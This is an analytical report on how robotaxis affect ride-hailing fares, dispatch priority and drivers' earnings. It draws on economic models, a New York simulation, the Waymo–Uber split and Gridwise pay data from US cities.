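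Lian and van Ryzin compare a shared dispatch system with separate ones, and a single robotaxi supplier with many competing ones. That makes four possible markets:

| | Many competing robotaxi suppliers | One robotaxi supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dispatch | Lower fares than with drivers alone, and lower than with one supplier | Lower fares than with drivers alone |
| Separate dispatch | No guarantee of lower fares | No guarantee, and higher fares if driver supply is elastic enough |

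Density explains the difference between the rows. In their online appendix, Lian and van Ryzin start from the number of cars a service needs:

*cars needed = idle cars + rides per hour × (pickup time + ride time)*

In a busier service pickups are shorter, so each car spends more of its time carrying passengers. The fare only has to cover what drivers require:

*fare per hour of riding = hourly earnings drivers require / utilisation*

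The made-up city from the section on matching shows what happens when a separate robotaxi app takes rides away from drivers. Drivers here require $28 an hour, and the fare leaves out any platform fee:

| Rides per hour left to drivers | Drivers needed | Utilisation | Fare per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 197 | 76% | $9.20 |
| 300 | 105 | 72% | $9.78 |
| 100 | 39 | 64% | $11.01 |

The drivers' app has to raise its fare by 6% if it loses half its rides and by 20% if it loses five-sixths of them, because the remaining drivers spend more time waiting and driving to pickups.

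In this model, riders pay the same fare for a robotaxi as for a car with a driver, and as long as the city needs some drivers, the fare must be high enough to keep them working. A single robotaxi supplier can gain by keeping its fleet small enough that drivers remain necessary. It then collects the higher fare on its own rides, so the savings from removing the driver become profit instead of lowering fares. Competing suppliers would keep adding cars until a car earned no more than it cost.

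The result also depends on how drivers respond to pay. If the city needs only 105 drivers instead of 197, those who stay may be the ones willing to work for less. If they accept less than $26.36 an hour, the fare would fall below $9.20 despite the longer pickups. If supply is highly elastic, meaning that nearly all drivers require $28, nothing offsets the loss of density and fares end up higher than in a market without robotaxis.

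With shared dispatch, a rider can get the nearest car of either kind, so the drivers keep the benefit of density. Fewer drivers are needed, and the fare falls if those who remain will work for less. If every driver requires exactly $28, the formula implies that the fare doesn't change in any hour when drivers are still working. Riders would then gain only when the robotaxis could serve everyone on their own. In a variant with no density effect and less than perfectly elastic driver supply, shared and separate dispatch give the same result, and robotaxis always lower fares.

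The US market is moving towards separate dispatch. *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* (Washenko, 2026) reports the end of one shared arrangement. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo will launch its own app in those two cities in January 2028. *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (Slashdot, 2026) relays an interview in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the current experience on Uber's app a "crapshoot", apparently because riders can't be sure which kind of car will come. Pooling both kinds of car in one app causes that uncertainty, but it also shortens pickups.

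Uber has been lobbying for what it calls hybrid networks, in which a request can go to a robotaxi or a driver. In New Jersey it proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of a service's trips in a three-year pilot, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Waymo favours high licence fees for new robotaxi operators, which would reduce the competition that Lian and van Ryzin find lowers fares.

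Lian and van Ryzin's results support shared dispatch but not a quota of trips for drivers. If 85% of trips were reserved for drivers, fares would have to cover drivers' pay at almost every hour, however cheap robotaxis became. MBI Deep Dives notes that under such a rule, Waymo would have to join an app like Uber's or hire its own drivers. The fare formula leaves out platform fees. An app that handled every request in a city could raise its fee to keep part of the savings, in which case shared dispatch might no longer guarantee cheaper rides.

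### When robotaxis hurt the platforms that use them

A platform could also run robotaxis alongside its drivers. Siddiq and Taylor (2022), in *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, study two platforms that compete for the same riders and drivers and can both obtain robotaxis. The platforms choose fares, drivers' pay and, if they own the cars, how many to buy.

An earlier working paper by Siddiq and Taylor, which gives robotaxis to only one platform, sets out the order of moves. The platform picks its fleet size first, because that is a long-term decision. Both platforms then see the fleet and set fares and pay. Straight-line equations describe the response:

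*rides requested on a platform = a − b × own fare + c × rival's fare*

*drivers willing to work for it = f × own pay − g × rival's pay*

A large *c* means that riders switch easily between the two apps, and a large *g* means that drivers do. Each ride takes one unit of robotaxi capacity or one unit of drivers' labour. Siddiq and Taylor leave out waiting times, so the density effects that produce Lian and van Ryzin's results can't occur.

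In the 2022 version, the outcome depends on what robotaxis cost and who owns them:

| Owner of the robotaxis | Cost of a robotaxi | Platforms' profit | Riders and drivers combined | Everyone combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Low | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Platforms | High | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Individuals | Low | Loss | Gain | Gain |
| Individuals | High | Gain | Loss | Gain |

The line between low and high cost can lie at a different point for each outcome.

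A platform that has bought robotaxis lowers its fares to fill them, and its rival has to respond. Suppose each platform keeps $6 of a $20 fare. If fares fall by $2 while the average cost of a trip, across drivers and robotaxis, falls by only $1, each platform keeps $5. Neither platform can avoid this loss by giving up its robotaxis alone, because it would have higher costs and still face its rival's low fares. If robotaxis are cheap enough, the savings exceed the lost revenue.

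Private ownership of the cars reverses the effect of their cost on platform profits. The platform pays for a car only when it needs one, so it has no idle fleet to fill. But if the cars are cheap, a rival can call up as many as it likes and start a price war at any time. Expensive cars make this harder, which protects both platforms' profits.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains that drivers lose whenever robotaxis arrive. Cheap robotaxis lower fares a lot, and because there are many more riders than drivers, riders' combined gains exceed drivers' losses. Expensive robotaxis hurt drivers less, but they lower fares too little for riders' gains to cover drivers' losses. A "Gain" in the fourth column of the table can therefore include a large loss for every driver in the city, unless someone compensates them.

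A platform without robotaxis may benefit when its rival gets them. The rival needs fewer drivers and bids less for them, so the platform without robotaxis can pay its own drivers less. But the rival also cuts fares, which draws riders away. In the working paper, the net effect depends on whether drivers or riders are relatively more sensitive to what the other platform offers. Lyft could in principle gain from an Uber robotaxi fleet, while Lyft's drivers would earn less.

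Tesla's plan to let owners rent out their cars comes closest to the private case. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) notes that private cars are in use only around 10% of the time, which leaves plenty of idle cars to rent. By MBI Deep Dives' account, the paper finds that a platform should own enough cars to meet steady demand and rent private ones for the peaks. In the paper's model, the platform takes almost all the profit, and owners receive little more than enough to compensate them for going without the car. But the model has only one platform, so it can't produce the price war that Siddiq and Taylor describe. If two platforms competed for private cars, owners might well get more.

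### Whether an outside owner will supply the cars

In Austin and Atlanta, Uber doesn't own the robotaxis on its app, and Waymo doesn't control how many rides they get. *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, by Freund, Lobel and Zhao, studies the problems this can cause. It models a platform, a robotaxi supplier and human drivers who work as independent contractors, and considers four ways of organising the business: an open platform to which the supplier and the drivers bring their own cars, a robotaxi-only service run by the supplier, a platform that leases robotaxis, and one integrated company.

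Freund, Lobel and Zhao's key assumption is that drivers leave a platform if they don't get enough trips. A platform that wants drivers for the evening peak therefore has to give them some work in the afternoon, even when a robotaxi could do it. They find that robotaxis risk being underused in every arrangement except the one without drivers.

A company that owns both the platform and the robotaxis weighs the cost of an idle car against the benefit of keeping drivers, whereas an outside supplier bears that cost but gets little of the benefit. If a robotaxi costs its owner $120 a day and each trip brings in $8 after running costs, the owner needs 15 trips a day to break even. With 19 trips the car earns $32 a day, but if the platform moves five of them to drivers, it loses $8. A supplier who expects this won't provide the car, even if the city would be better served with it.

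Such losses discourage the supplier from adding cars, and in the model there is no limit to how much worse an open platform can do than an integrated company, though this doesn't mean the gap is large in a typical city. As a remedy, Freund, Lobel and Zhao propose a usage commitment, in which the platform promises the robotaxis a certain amount of work. In the example, a guarantee of 15 trips a day would be enough to keep the car in service. With careful commitments, an open platform can do better than either leasing or a robotaxi-only service.

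The end of the Waymo and Uber partnership looks like a case of this misalignment, but the evidence is thin. MBI Deep Dives notes that Waymo has added no new city on Uber's app since Atlanta in June 2025, and that the two companies have traded accusations over "unsustainable" economics. The Financial Times report relayed by IT之家 describes other disputes over routes, car cleanliness and how freely Uber could deploy the cars. Neither account shows that Uber left Waymo's cars idle. Waymo may simply want to deal with riders directly, whatever guarantee Uber offers.

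A platform's commitment to robotaxis also hurts drivers. When there are few requests, each trip the platform has promised to a robotaxi leaves one fewer for drivers.

### Which assumptions the 2026 market meets

Most of the models that predict harm from robotaxis do so only when robotaxis are expensive. In the earlier cost example, a driver and car cost the platform $2.33 per paid mile and a robotaxi costs $2.63, or 13% more, excluding each company's app costs. By that rough estimate, the 2026 market meets this condition, but it could stop doing so fairly soon. If 70% of a robotaxi's miles were paid instead of 54%, it would cost $2.03 per paid mile, 13% less than a driver and car.

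Riders may be less impatient than the welfare warning requires. In mid-2025 Waymo provided about a fifth of the ride-hailing trips in its San Francisco service area despite its much higher fares. Riders who cared only about the fare and the wait would mostly have chosen a driver, so many Waymo riders evidently value something else, perhaps privacy or the car's novelty, which will wear off.

Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Should traditional ride-hailing firms develop robotaxi service?*, model a ride-hailing firm that competes with a robotaxi firm and chooses whether to add its own robotaxis. Riders can prefer either human drivers or robotaxis. The ride-hailing firm adds robotaxis when riders prefer human drivers, possibly because its robotaxis then take few riders from its drivers. When riders prefer robotaxis, it is more likely to add them only if the investment is less efficient. Riders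 gain when the firm adds robotaxis, but total welfare may fall.

Judging by Hall's review, the assumption of elastic driver supply probably holds. Elastic supply lets a platform expand cheaply, which makes the platform harder to displace. It also makes it more likely that robotaxi entry reduces the number of cars, or that a single robotaxi firm with a separate app raises fares. Drivers with good alternatives lose less when supply is elastic, but full-time drivers are less flexible, and Truslow and Higgins expect them to lose the most if robotaxis serve only the steady part of demand.

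Robotaxi ownership is closer to Siddiq and Taylor's platform-owned case. Companies and their partners own nearly all robotaxis in service, and Siddiq regards partnerships as similar to platform ownership because the partners decide how many cars to deploy before they know the demand. When costs are high, this case is the worst row of the table. Platforms lose, riders and drivers lose as a group, and society as a whole loses. But Siddiq and Taylor's model has two platforms that both use robotaxis, while the main robotaxi operator in San Francisco is a rival with its own app. Noh and colleagues' model and the separate-dispatch half of Lian and van Ryzin's are more relevant to that city.

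### What happens if robotaxi costs keep falling

Uber makes a version of the resilience argument to investors. According to MBI Deep Dives, it claims that a robotaxi-only rival must either keep many cars idle or give riders worse service. Uber has an interest in making this claim, but it follows from the fixed size of a robotaxi fleet, and Noh and colleagues independently reach a similar conclusion.

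The strongest reply is that idle cars matter less as cars get cheaper. Tunca's own threshold is a robotaxi fare of about half the platform's, or $1.67 a mile against a platform fare of $3.33. Boston Consulting Group projects a cost of about $1.29 a mile, which would leave some room for profit at that fare.

If costs fell from $2.63 by 13% a year, as McKinsey thought possible, they would reach $1.67 in a little over three years. At the 7% a year implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast, this would take a little over six years. Both forecasts may be optimistic, and a robotaxi firm needs fares above its costs. Still, the forecasts cast doubt on Tunca's view that such fares are unlikely within five to ten years.

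A platform under pressure could also lower the threshold by taking a smaller share of the fare. If it kept 50 cents a mile instead of $1.00 and paid drivers the same, its fare would be $2.83 a mile, and a robotaxi firm would have to charge about $1.42 a mile to halve it. At the same rates of decline, the robotaxi firm's costs would take four to nine years to fall to that level. However, Waymo's share in San Francisco suggests that a robotaxi firm may not need to halve fares to take a large part of the market. Alphabet's money also lets Waymo bear losses for longer than a firm that needs each fleet to be profitable.

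Driver platforms have other defences. *Facing autonomous ride-hailing* (2026) models two driver platforms competing with one robotaxi platform and finds that teaming up makes sense for them with even a relatively small increase in loyal passengers. According to Washenko, Uber may also rely more on its own robotaxis now that Waymo is leaving Uber's app.

Uber could therefore survive cheap robotaxis by dispatching them, but that would not help its drivers. Tunca and Xu suggest that their findings may ease fears that technology will replace people, because platforms that use human drivers are likely to last. In their model, though, the platform lasts by matching low fares, and it can pass much of the cost on to drivers. In the price-war example, the platform still made 70 cents per paid mile after its drivers' net pay fell by 42%.

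## Economic models of robotaxis and drivers on one platform

Drivers can lose income to robotaxis even without a price war. On a mixed platform, the company that sets the fare also decides which requests drivers receive, as Uber does in Austin and Atlanta. It can offer the next request to a robotaxi instead of a driver, which lowers the driver's income without changing the pay per trip.

### How dispatch priority drives drivers away

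Suppose 1,000 drivers on one app complete 2,000 trips an hour between them. Each trip leaves the driver $10 after car costs, as in the earlier $20 example, so a driver earns $20 an hour. Drivers could earn the same elsewhere, so some leave if their pay falls below $20. A car that never had to wait could complete 2.5 trips an hour.

The platform now adds 200 robotaxis and offers them every request first. They are always busy and take 500 trips an hour, which leaves 1.5 trips for each driver and cuts hourly pay to $15. Drivers leave until those who remain are back at $20:

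*drivers who stay = trips left for drivers × net pay per trip / outside hourly wage*

That is 1,500 × $10 / $20, or 750 drivers. So 250 drivers leave when 200 robotaxis arrive, and the city has 950 cars instead of 1,000. Each robotaxi displaces 1.25 drivers because it completes 2.5 trips an hour and a driver needs two to stay. The total number of cars falls whenever a robotaxi completes more trips an hour than a driver needs to stay.

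The 950 cars could still complete 2,000 trips an hour, but only 150 of them would be idle at any moment instead of 200. By the density formula, the average pickup would be 15% longer, and some riders would give up. With those trips lost, a few more drivers would leave.

Other dispatch rules give different results. The table assumes that another 200 riders an hour couldn't get a car before the robotaxis came, and that robotaxis serve all of them if drivers have priority. It doesn't include how riders react to longer or shorter waits.

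| Who gets requests first | Trips per robotaxi per hour | Drivers who stay | All cars | Idle cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no robotaxis) | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Robotaxis | 2.5 | 750 | 950 | 150 |
| Neither kind | 2 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Drivers | 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 320 |

Riders and drivers both do best when drivers have priority, but the robotaxis, which the platform has already paid for, then carry passengers or drive to them only 40% of the time. On a $20 trip, the platform keeps $6 if a driver takes the request and about $12 after insurance, charging and repairs if its own robotaxi does. It may therefore prefer to give robotaxis priority even if it loses some riders.

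Who bears the loss depends on what drivers could earn elsewhere. If the 1,000 drivers could earn only $12 elsewhere, and nobody else wanted to join, they would all keep driving for $15. Riders would have 1,200 cars and shorter waits, and every driver would earn a quarter less.

### Why service can get worse before it gets better

In *On the Societal Impact of Human-Technology Interaction*, a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, Gao (2024) models how a profit-seeking platform would act as its robotaxi fleet grows. Gao developed this part of the dissertation with Francisco Castro and Sébastien Martin. In their model, idle cars queue in each district, requests arrive at random, and a rider who finds no car leaves at once. Drivers join or leave the platform until their earnings match what they could earn elsewhere, and the platform takes this into account.

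While the platform has few robotaxis, it gives them full priority. More drivers leave than robotaxis arrive, so the share of requests it serves falls. Eventually, losing another driver would cost the platform more in fares than robotaxi priority brings in. It then relaxes the priority just enough for each new robotaxi to replace one driver, and service stays at its lowest level until the last driver has gone. After that, each new robotaxi adds to the total number of vehicles, and service recovers.

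Gao finds an exception when drivers receive only a small share of the fare, below about 40% in one numerical example. The platform then earns so much on each driver's trip that it gives drivers priority over robotaxis. Gao considers this unlikely in practice, because a platform that paid so little would have too few drivers.

In a city with several districts, the platform prefers to keep robotaxis where demand is dense, because they find their next passenger quickly there. Drivers do more of the work in quiet districts, where they earn less per hour. As drivers leave, quiet districts lose more service than busy ones.

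### The New York simulation

Gao and two co-authors then tested these results in a simulation of New York City. The simulation uses 1,093,431 trips on Uber, Lyft and Via that began between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020, and treats the three apps as one company. Drivers receive 75% of the fare and stay only if they earn $33 an hour.

In Gao's simulation, each rider sees the nearest robotaxi and the nearest human driver, with a price and a waiting time for both, and picks one or cancels. The platform creates dispatch priority through prices instead of assigning cars directly. It can make robotaxis cheaper than drivers everywhere and adjust either price according to whether the trip ends in Manhattan. In the most profitable combination Gao found, the platform used discounts to fill its robotaxis and keep them in busy areas.

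With no robotaxis, the city had 14,000 drivers at work. With 8,000 robotaxis, almost all of them had left:

| | No robotaxis | 8,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests served, whole city | 90.2% | 68.7% |
| Requests served, Times Square | 99.0% | about 91% |
| Requests served, Central Harlem | 88.6% | about 57% |
| Average wait | 1.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

Each robotaxi served about a third more requests than a driver had, but there were far fewer cars. In the worst-affected outer areas, completed trips fell by up to 39%. Waits grew by 0.6 minutes in Times Square and by up to three minutes in the suburbs. These waits are shorter than real ones because the simulation underestimates travel times.

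How much service an area lost depended on its location as well as its demand. Alphabet City, in Lower Manhattan, has less than half the request density of the northern Upper East Side, but it lost 18.9% of its service, compared with 24.4% for the northern Upper East Side. Cars from busy neighbouring districts could reach Alphabet City quickly, while cars in the northern Upper East Side left to pick up riders in the quieter areas nearby. Areas where more trips end than begin also lost less service, because drop-offs kept bringing cars into them.

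Gao repeated the simulation with other assumptions. The baseline sets a robotaxi's running cost at zero, which is too low. But the share of requests served still fell by about 16 percentage points when the running cost was set at either $10 or $40 for each hour with a passenger, a range that includes the roughly $28 implied by the earlier cost example. At $60, the share rose by four points. It also rose if riders disliked robotaxis enough to need a discount of $60 an hour to accept one. When drivers received only half the fare, 46.6% of requests were served before robotaxis arrived, and robotaxis added 18 points by serving requests that drivers had left unserved.

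The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum* summarises a different version of the same research, in which 13,000 drivers served 93% of requests and 9,000 robotaxis served 84%, a drop of nine points instead of more than 21. But waits in some suburbs grew by 20 minutes in that version. The researchers also chose the figure of 8,000 robotaxis and left out the cars' purchase price, so they did not show that a platform would stop at that number. They simulated only one company, so no rival could pick up the riders it leaves unserved in Harlem.

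Castro, Gao and Martin advise platforms to adjust their dispatch rules and balance drivers' earnings against profit before too many drivers leave. But in the simulation, the platform's profit, excluding the cost of the cars, kept rising while service declined. A platform in that position would have little reason to follow the advice, so the dissertation suggests that governments consider careful regulation. *Regulating Transportation Network Companies with a Mixture of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ao et al., 2021) examines rules that would protect drivers and make service more equal between areas.

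*Coordination of competitive robots and workers in on-demand logistics services* (2026) proposes giving robotaxis the less profitable requests, such as those with difficult pickups or heavy traffic, and giving drivers the more valuable ones. This is almost the opposite of what Gao's platform does. It could benefit platforms as well as drivers, because a driver who spends an hour on a badly paid trip may quit. But it would work only where robotaxis can handle the difficult pickups.

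### When a platform should put drivers first

Another chapter of the dissertation derives a rule for any company that combines its own workforce with contractors. The company should compare the extra revenue from one more hour of contractors' time with the hourly earnings contractors need. Suppose drivers need $28 an hour before car costs. If another hour of driving would add $20 in fares, the platform has too many drivers and should favour its own robotaxis. If it would add $40, the platform should favour drivers, even though its robotaxis will wait longer.

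Favouring drivers is worthwhile in a shortage because the benefits reinforce each other. When drivers earn more, more of them work. Riders then wait less and request more trips, which raises drivers' earnings again.

Giving robotaxis priority raises profit immediately, whether the city has too many drivers or too few, because the drivers haven't left yet. Earlier research cited by Gao found that drivers take several weeks to adjust to a change in earnings. A platform that tested robotaxi priority for two weeks could therefore see higher profits and adopt a rule that loses money by the end of the quarter.

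Priority matters less if the platform can set drivers' pay freely, lowering it when there are too many drivers and raising it when there are too few. Gao shows that treating robotaxis and drivers equally can then be as profitable as any other rule. Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan (2019), in *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks*, reach a similar result with a different model. They compare putting robotaxis first, putting drivers first and sharing requests in proportion to the available cars. All three rules give the platform the same maximum profit, because at the most profitable prices and pay every car has a rider, so priority has no effect. An earlier version, Wei, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019), assumed that a platform would put drivers first to keep them engaged.

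The result of Wei and colleagues requires steady demand and a separate rate of pay for each location. Real platforms have less freedom to vary pay. Gao notes that they rarely adjust their commission to the supply of drivers, and Lyft guarantees its drivers a share of the fare. Such a guarantee protects pay per trip better than pay per hour, because a platform can still reduce drivers' income through how it assigns trips.

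### How robotaxis could raise drivers' pay

Drivers may also gain from sharing a platform with robotaxis. *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a platform that sets drivers' wages and decides how many robotaxis to have and where they wait. Drivers choose whether to work and where to go when they have no passenger. In the model, robotaxis give the platform another way to serve riders, which makes drivers easier to replace (the displacement effect). They also let the platform influence where drivers go, which can make each driver more useful (the incentive effect).

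A made-up city can show how both effects arise. It gets 60 ride requests an hour downtown and 60 in the outskirts. Every ride takes 30 minutes and ends downtown, and driving to the outskirts empty takes 20 minutes. The city's 40 drivers all stay downtown, where they wait ten minutes for each rider and complete 1.5 trips an hour. Serving the outskirts would take them 50 minutes per trip, including the empty drive, while a downtown trip takes 40 minutes, including the wait. No driver therefore goes to the outskirts, and the platform loses every request there. Hiring another driver would only lengthen the queue of drivers downtown.

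The displacement effect appears when the platform then brings in 12 robotaxis, which take 24 of the downtown requests each hour. If all 40 drivers stayed downtown, each would complete one trip every 67 minutes. Ten of them go to the outskirts instead, and drivers in both places then complete one trip every 50 minutes, or 1.2 an hour. At $10 a trip, their hourly pay falls from $15 to $12.

But the platform now serves 12 requests an hour in the outskirts that it used to lose, and one more driver would add 1.2 trips an hour instead of none. This incentive effect gives the platform a reason to hire. If the first 40 drivers worked for $15 an hour, the platform will have to pay more than that to attract others, or over $12.50 a trip at 1.2 trips an hour. If fares from the outskirts cover that, the city ends up with more drivers and higher hourly pay than before the robotaxis came.

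Benjaafar and colleagues prove that in some cases the platform hires more drivers and their effective wages (roughly, hourly earnings with unpaid time included) go up. In other cases the displacement effect is larger and drivers lose. The outcome depends on the cost of robotaxis and the dispatch rule. In the made-up city, drivers can gain only because the platform had been losing requests that drivers didn't want to travel to, and those requests are worth more than the extra pay.

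In both this example and the New York simulation, robotaxis serve the busy centre and drivers serve the rest, but the outskirts gain service in the example and lose it in the simulation. This is partly because the baseline simulation moves idle cars around the city automatically, so drivers don't form the unproductive queues that robotaxis could break up. It also fixes drivers' share of the fare at 75%, which limits how far the platform can raise pay to keep them.

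Sending robotaxis to the centre isn't always the best choice for the platform either. Shuqin Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to any number of districts in *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers*. They give an example in which the platform earns more by leaving drivers the requests that need little empty driving and sending robotaxis to places where drivers wouldn't go.

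Gao, Wu and colleagues study a simple rule they call "AV-first", under which the platform earns as much as it can from its robotaxis and ignores how drivers will react. In a city with two districts, this rule never costs the platform more than 20% of the best possible profit, and their numerical tests suggest the same limit for larger cities. A platform might accept that loss in exchange for simpler software, although drivers could be much worse off. They also find that a platform may gain by hiding some requests from drivers, even requests that no robotaxi will serve, to stop drivers from gathering in the wrong place.

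### Why higher pay can leave fewer drivers

Raising pay to keep drivers can leave a platform with fewer of them, as Castro and Frazelle (2024) show in *Getting Out of Your Own Way*. In their model, the platform sets drivers' pay and also decides how many robotaxis to buy. Higher pay makes each driver's trip more expensive, so the platform has more to gain from robotaxis and buys more of them. Drivers then get fewer requests, which can outweigh the higher pay.

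For example, if a platform raises drivers' net pay from $10 to $12 a trip and they still complete two trips an hour, their hourly pay rises from $20 to $24. But if the platform also buys enough robotaxis to cut trips per driver to 1.6 an hour, hourly pay falls to $19.20 and some drivers leave. Losing a sixth of their trips would be enough to cancel out the 20% raise.

Castro and Frazelle find that a platform's profit can fall, by more than 38% in some cases, if it has the option to see how many drivers join and then buy more robotaxis to cover a shortfall. Drivers who expect a second purchase also expect fewer trips, so they want higher pay to join. The higher pay makes the second purchase more attractive, which gives drivers even more reason to expect it. Castro and Frazelle describe the result as a "race to the top" in wages and robotaxis that ends with few drivers recruited.

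The platform would be better off in these cases if it could credibly promise not to buy more robotaxis. The quota of human-driven trips that Uber proposed in New Jersey could work as such a promise, whatever Uber's reasons. The problem is more serious the faster a platform can add cars. If delivery takes a year, a driver deciding whether to work this month has little reason to worry about the next order, but a driver about to take out a five-year car loan has more.

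A legal pay floor could lead the platform to make the same purchases, since it also makes drivers more expensive relative to robotaxis. But if the platform can't get more robotaxis, or they remain too expensive, higher pay should attract more drivers, so Castro and Frazelle's result doesn't show that raising pay usually backfires.

### How many robotaxis a platform would buy

If the platform treats drivers and robotaxis equally, as in the third row of the first table, each hour of a robotaxi's time replaces one hour of a driver's. Profit then changes by the difference between their hourly costs, so the platform would want either as many robotaxis as possible or none. Jian Gao shows that dispatch priority can change this. If the platform can keep robotaxis much busier than drivers, they may be worth buying even when they cost more per hour, and the platform may run a mixed fleet.

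In the model behind the New York simulation, robotaxis replace every driver once their hourly cost is low enough. If both kinds of ride have the same price, the limit is:

*highest hourly fixed cost = outside wage × (1 − robotaxi's running cost / driver's pay)*

Running cost and pay are measured per hour with a passenger aboard. In the simulation's baseline, drivers need $33 an hour overall and receive about $56 for each hour with a passenger. With a running cost of $28, the limit is about $17.

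The robotaxi in the earlier cost example has fixed costs of $35,000 a year. If it runs 3,000 hours a year, those costs come to about $12 an hour, and the platform would replace every driver. If it runs only 750 hours, during the evening peak, they come to $47 an hour, and drivers can keep some or all of the work. So in this model, too, robotaxis serve steady demand before they take over the peaks. The calculation combines New York pay with illustrative costs. It treats steady and peak hours as separate markets because Gao's model holds demand constant.

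Gao and colleagues find that a platform that still needs drivers should keep all its robotaxis fully busy. This seems to contradict *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, in which a platform may leave robotaxis underused to keep drivers from quitting. But Gao and colleagues first hold the number of drivers fixed, so keeping robotaxis busy can't make drivers quit. They later let drivers quit and let the platform choose how many robotaxis to buy, but they have to solve that version numerically.

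Castro and Frazelle, and separately Jian Gao, expect drivers to disappear from the platform if robotaxis become cheap enough. Any gain from the incentive effect may therefore last only while robotaxis are cheap enough to buy but too expensive to replace all drivers.

### Telling whether drivers gain or lose

The dissertation's model can't measure how much drivers lose because it assumes they all earn the same wage whether they stay or leave. Riders in the outskirts bear the loss by assumption. Benjaafar and colleagues allow drivers' effective wages to rise or fall, which makes their model more useful for judging drivers' welfare, though it doesn't show which would happen in a particular city.

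The models do predict different patterns in a platform's records:

| | Drivers' pay per trip | Drivers' trips per hour | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi priority, fixed share of the fare (Gao) | Follows the fare | Fall, then recover as drivers leave | Falls by more than the robotaxis added |
| Strong incentive effect (Benjaafar and colleagues) | May rise | Can rise or fall | Can rise |
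| Higher wage and more robotaxis (Castro and Frazelle) | Rises | Fall | Can fall |

Pay per trip alone could be misleading, since it can rise both when drivers are benefiting and when they are about to leave. Hourly earnings and the number of active drivers would be more informative. Service in the outskirts would also be useful to track, since it should improve if drivers are spreading out and get worse if they are quitting.

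A researcher could test whether robotaxis have dispatch priority by comparing how many trips an hour robotaxis and drivers complete in the same district at the same time. If robotaxis complete many more, they probably have priority, although riders' preferences or drivers' refusals could explain part of the gap. Platforms have this data but seldom publish it.

The cost of a robotaxi affects dispatch most when the platform has paid for the car, as in most of these models. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo bears that cost, so Uber has less reason to give robotaxis rides ahead of drivers. Records from those cities could therefore understate how much priority Uber would give robotaxis it owned.

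Drivers' outside options are the hardest of these facts to observe because they differ so much between people. A student who drives on Fridays may stop after one bad evening, while a full-time driver with a car loan may keep driving for $15 an hour. A platform that looked only at the number of drivers would see no problem in the second case.

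## Driver pay data from US cities with robotaxis

Gridwise, a firm whose app tracks drivers' earnings, has published three reports on US cities with robotaxis. In September 2025 and January 2026, it found that drivers in several of these cities were earning less per hour than a year earlier. In autumn 2026, it found that drivers in San Francisco, where Waymo has its largest fleet, were earning 16% more per quarter than two years before. These findings can all be correct because the reports cover different periods and measure pay differently.

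### Hourly pay in 2025

The two earlier reports track gross hourly pay, before car costs. The September report compares July 2025 with July 2024, and its figures appear in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. The January report compares the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024, and its figures for each city appear in The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*.

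| Change in gross hourly pay | July 2024 to July 2025 | Late 2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% |
| Austin | −5.3% | No fall |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% |
| Atlanta | Not covered | No fall |
| United States | +1.0% | +1.8% |

All four cities in the September report had better pay figures in the January one. Over roughly the same months, Waymo's San Francisco fleet grew from 800 cars to more than 1,000, according to The Rideshare Guy, so pay there didn't fall more steeply as robotaxis were added. July 2025 was also unusual in Los Angeles. Hubbard notes that protests there held down Waymo's ridership until September. The protests probably reduced drivers' trips too.

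The fall in drivers' pay in Austin is the hardest to attribute to robotaxis. In the September report, drivers' utilisation there rose by 1.3%, so they weren't waiting longer for passengers, but their hourly pay fell by 5.3%. Their pay for each hour with a passenger aboard must therefore have fallen by about 6.5%. Waymo could have caused that only by taking the best-paid trips or by pushing down pay for all trips, which seems unlikely because it had only about 100 cars in the city at the time.

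Cuts in incentive pay don't explain the pattern either. Incentives per trip fell by 47% nationally and by more than 64% in Los Angeles and Phoenix. In San Francisco they fell by about the national average, yet hourly pay fell the most there.

### Fewer trips or longer trips

Gridwise Analytics (2026) put more weight on another number in its January report. Drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 2.6% nationally. What this does to income depends on what each trip pays:

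*gross hourly pay = trips per hour × pay per trip*

A driver who completes two trips an hour at $14 each earns $28 an hour. If trips fall by 5.3%, to 1.894 an hour, the driver needs $14.78 per trip, or 5.6% more, to earn the same (1 / 0.947 = 1.056).

Trips per hour fell by nearly 10% in Los Angeles, but hourly pay fell by only 3.7%, so pay per trip must have risen by about 7%. It would have had to rise by about 11% to make up for the drop in trips. The same calculation gives a national rise in pay per trip of about 4.5%.

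Longer trips could explain both changes, since a long trip pays more and leaves time for fewer others. Quartz reports that utilisation fell by 2.5% in the robotaxi cities and by 2.1% nationally. If both are relative changes, they allow a rough estimate of how long trips took:

*time per trip = utilisation / trips per hour*

By this formula, the average trip took about 3% longer than a year earlier in the robotaxi cities and 0.5% longer nationally. So most of the gap in trips per hour came from longer trips, and very little from extra waiting. Drivers in the robotaxi cities spent more of their time without a passenger than a year earlier, as Quartz says, but the increase was almost as large elsewhere.

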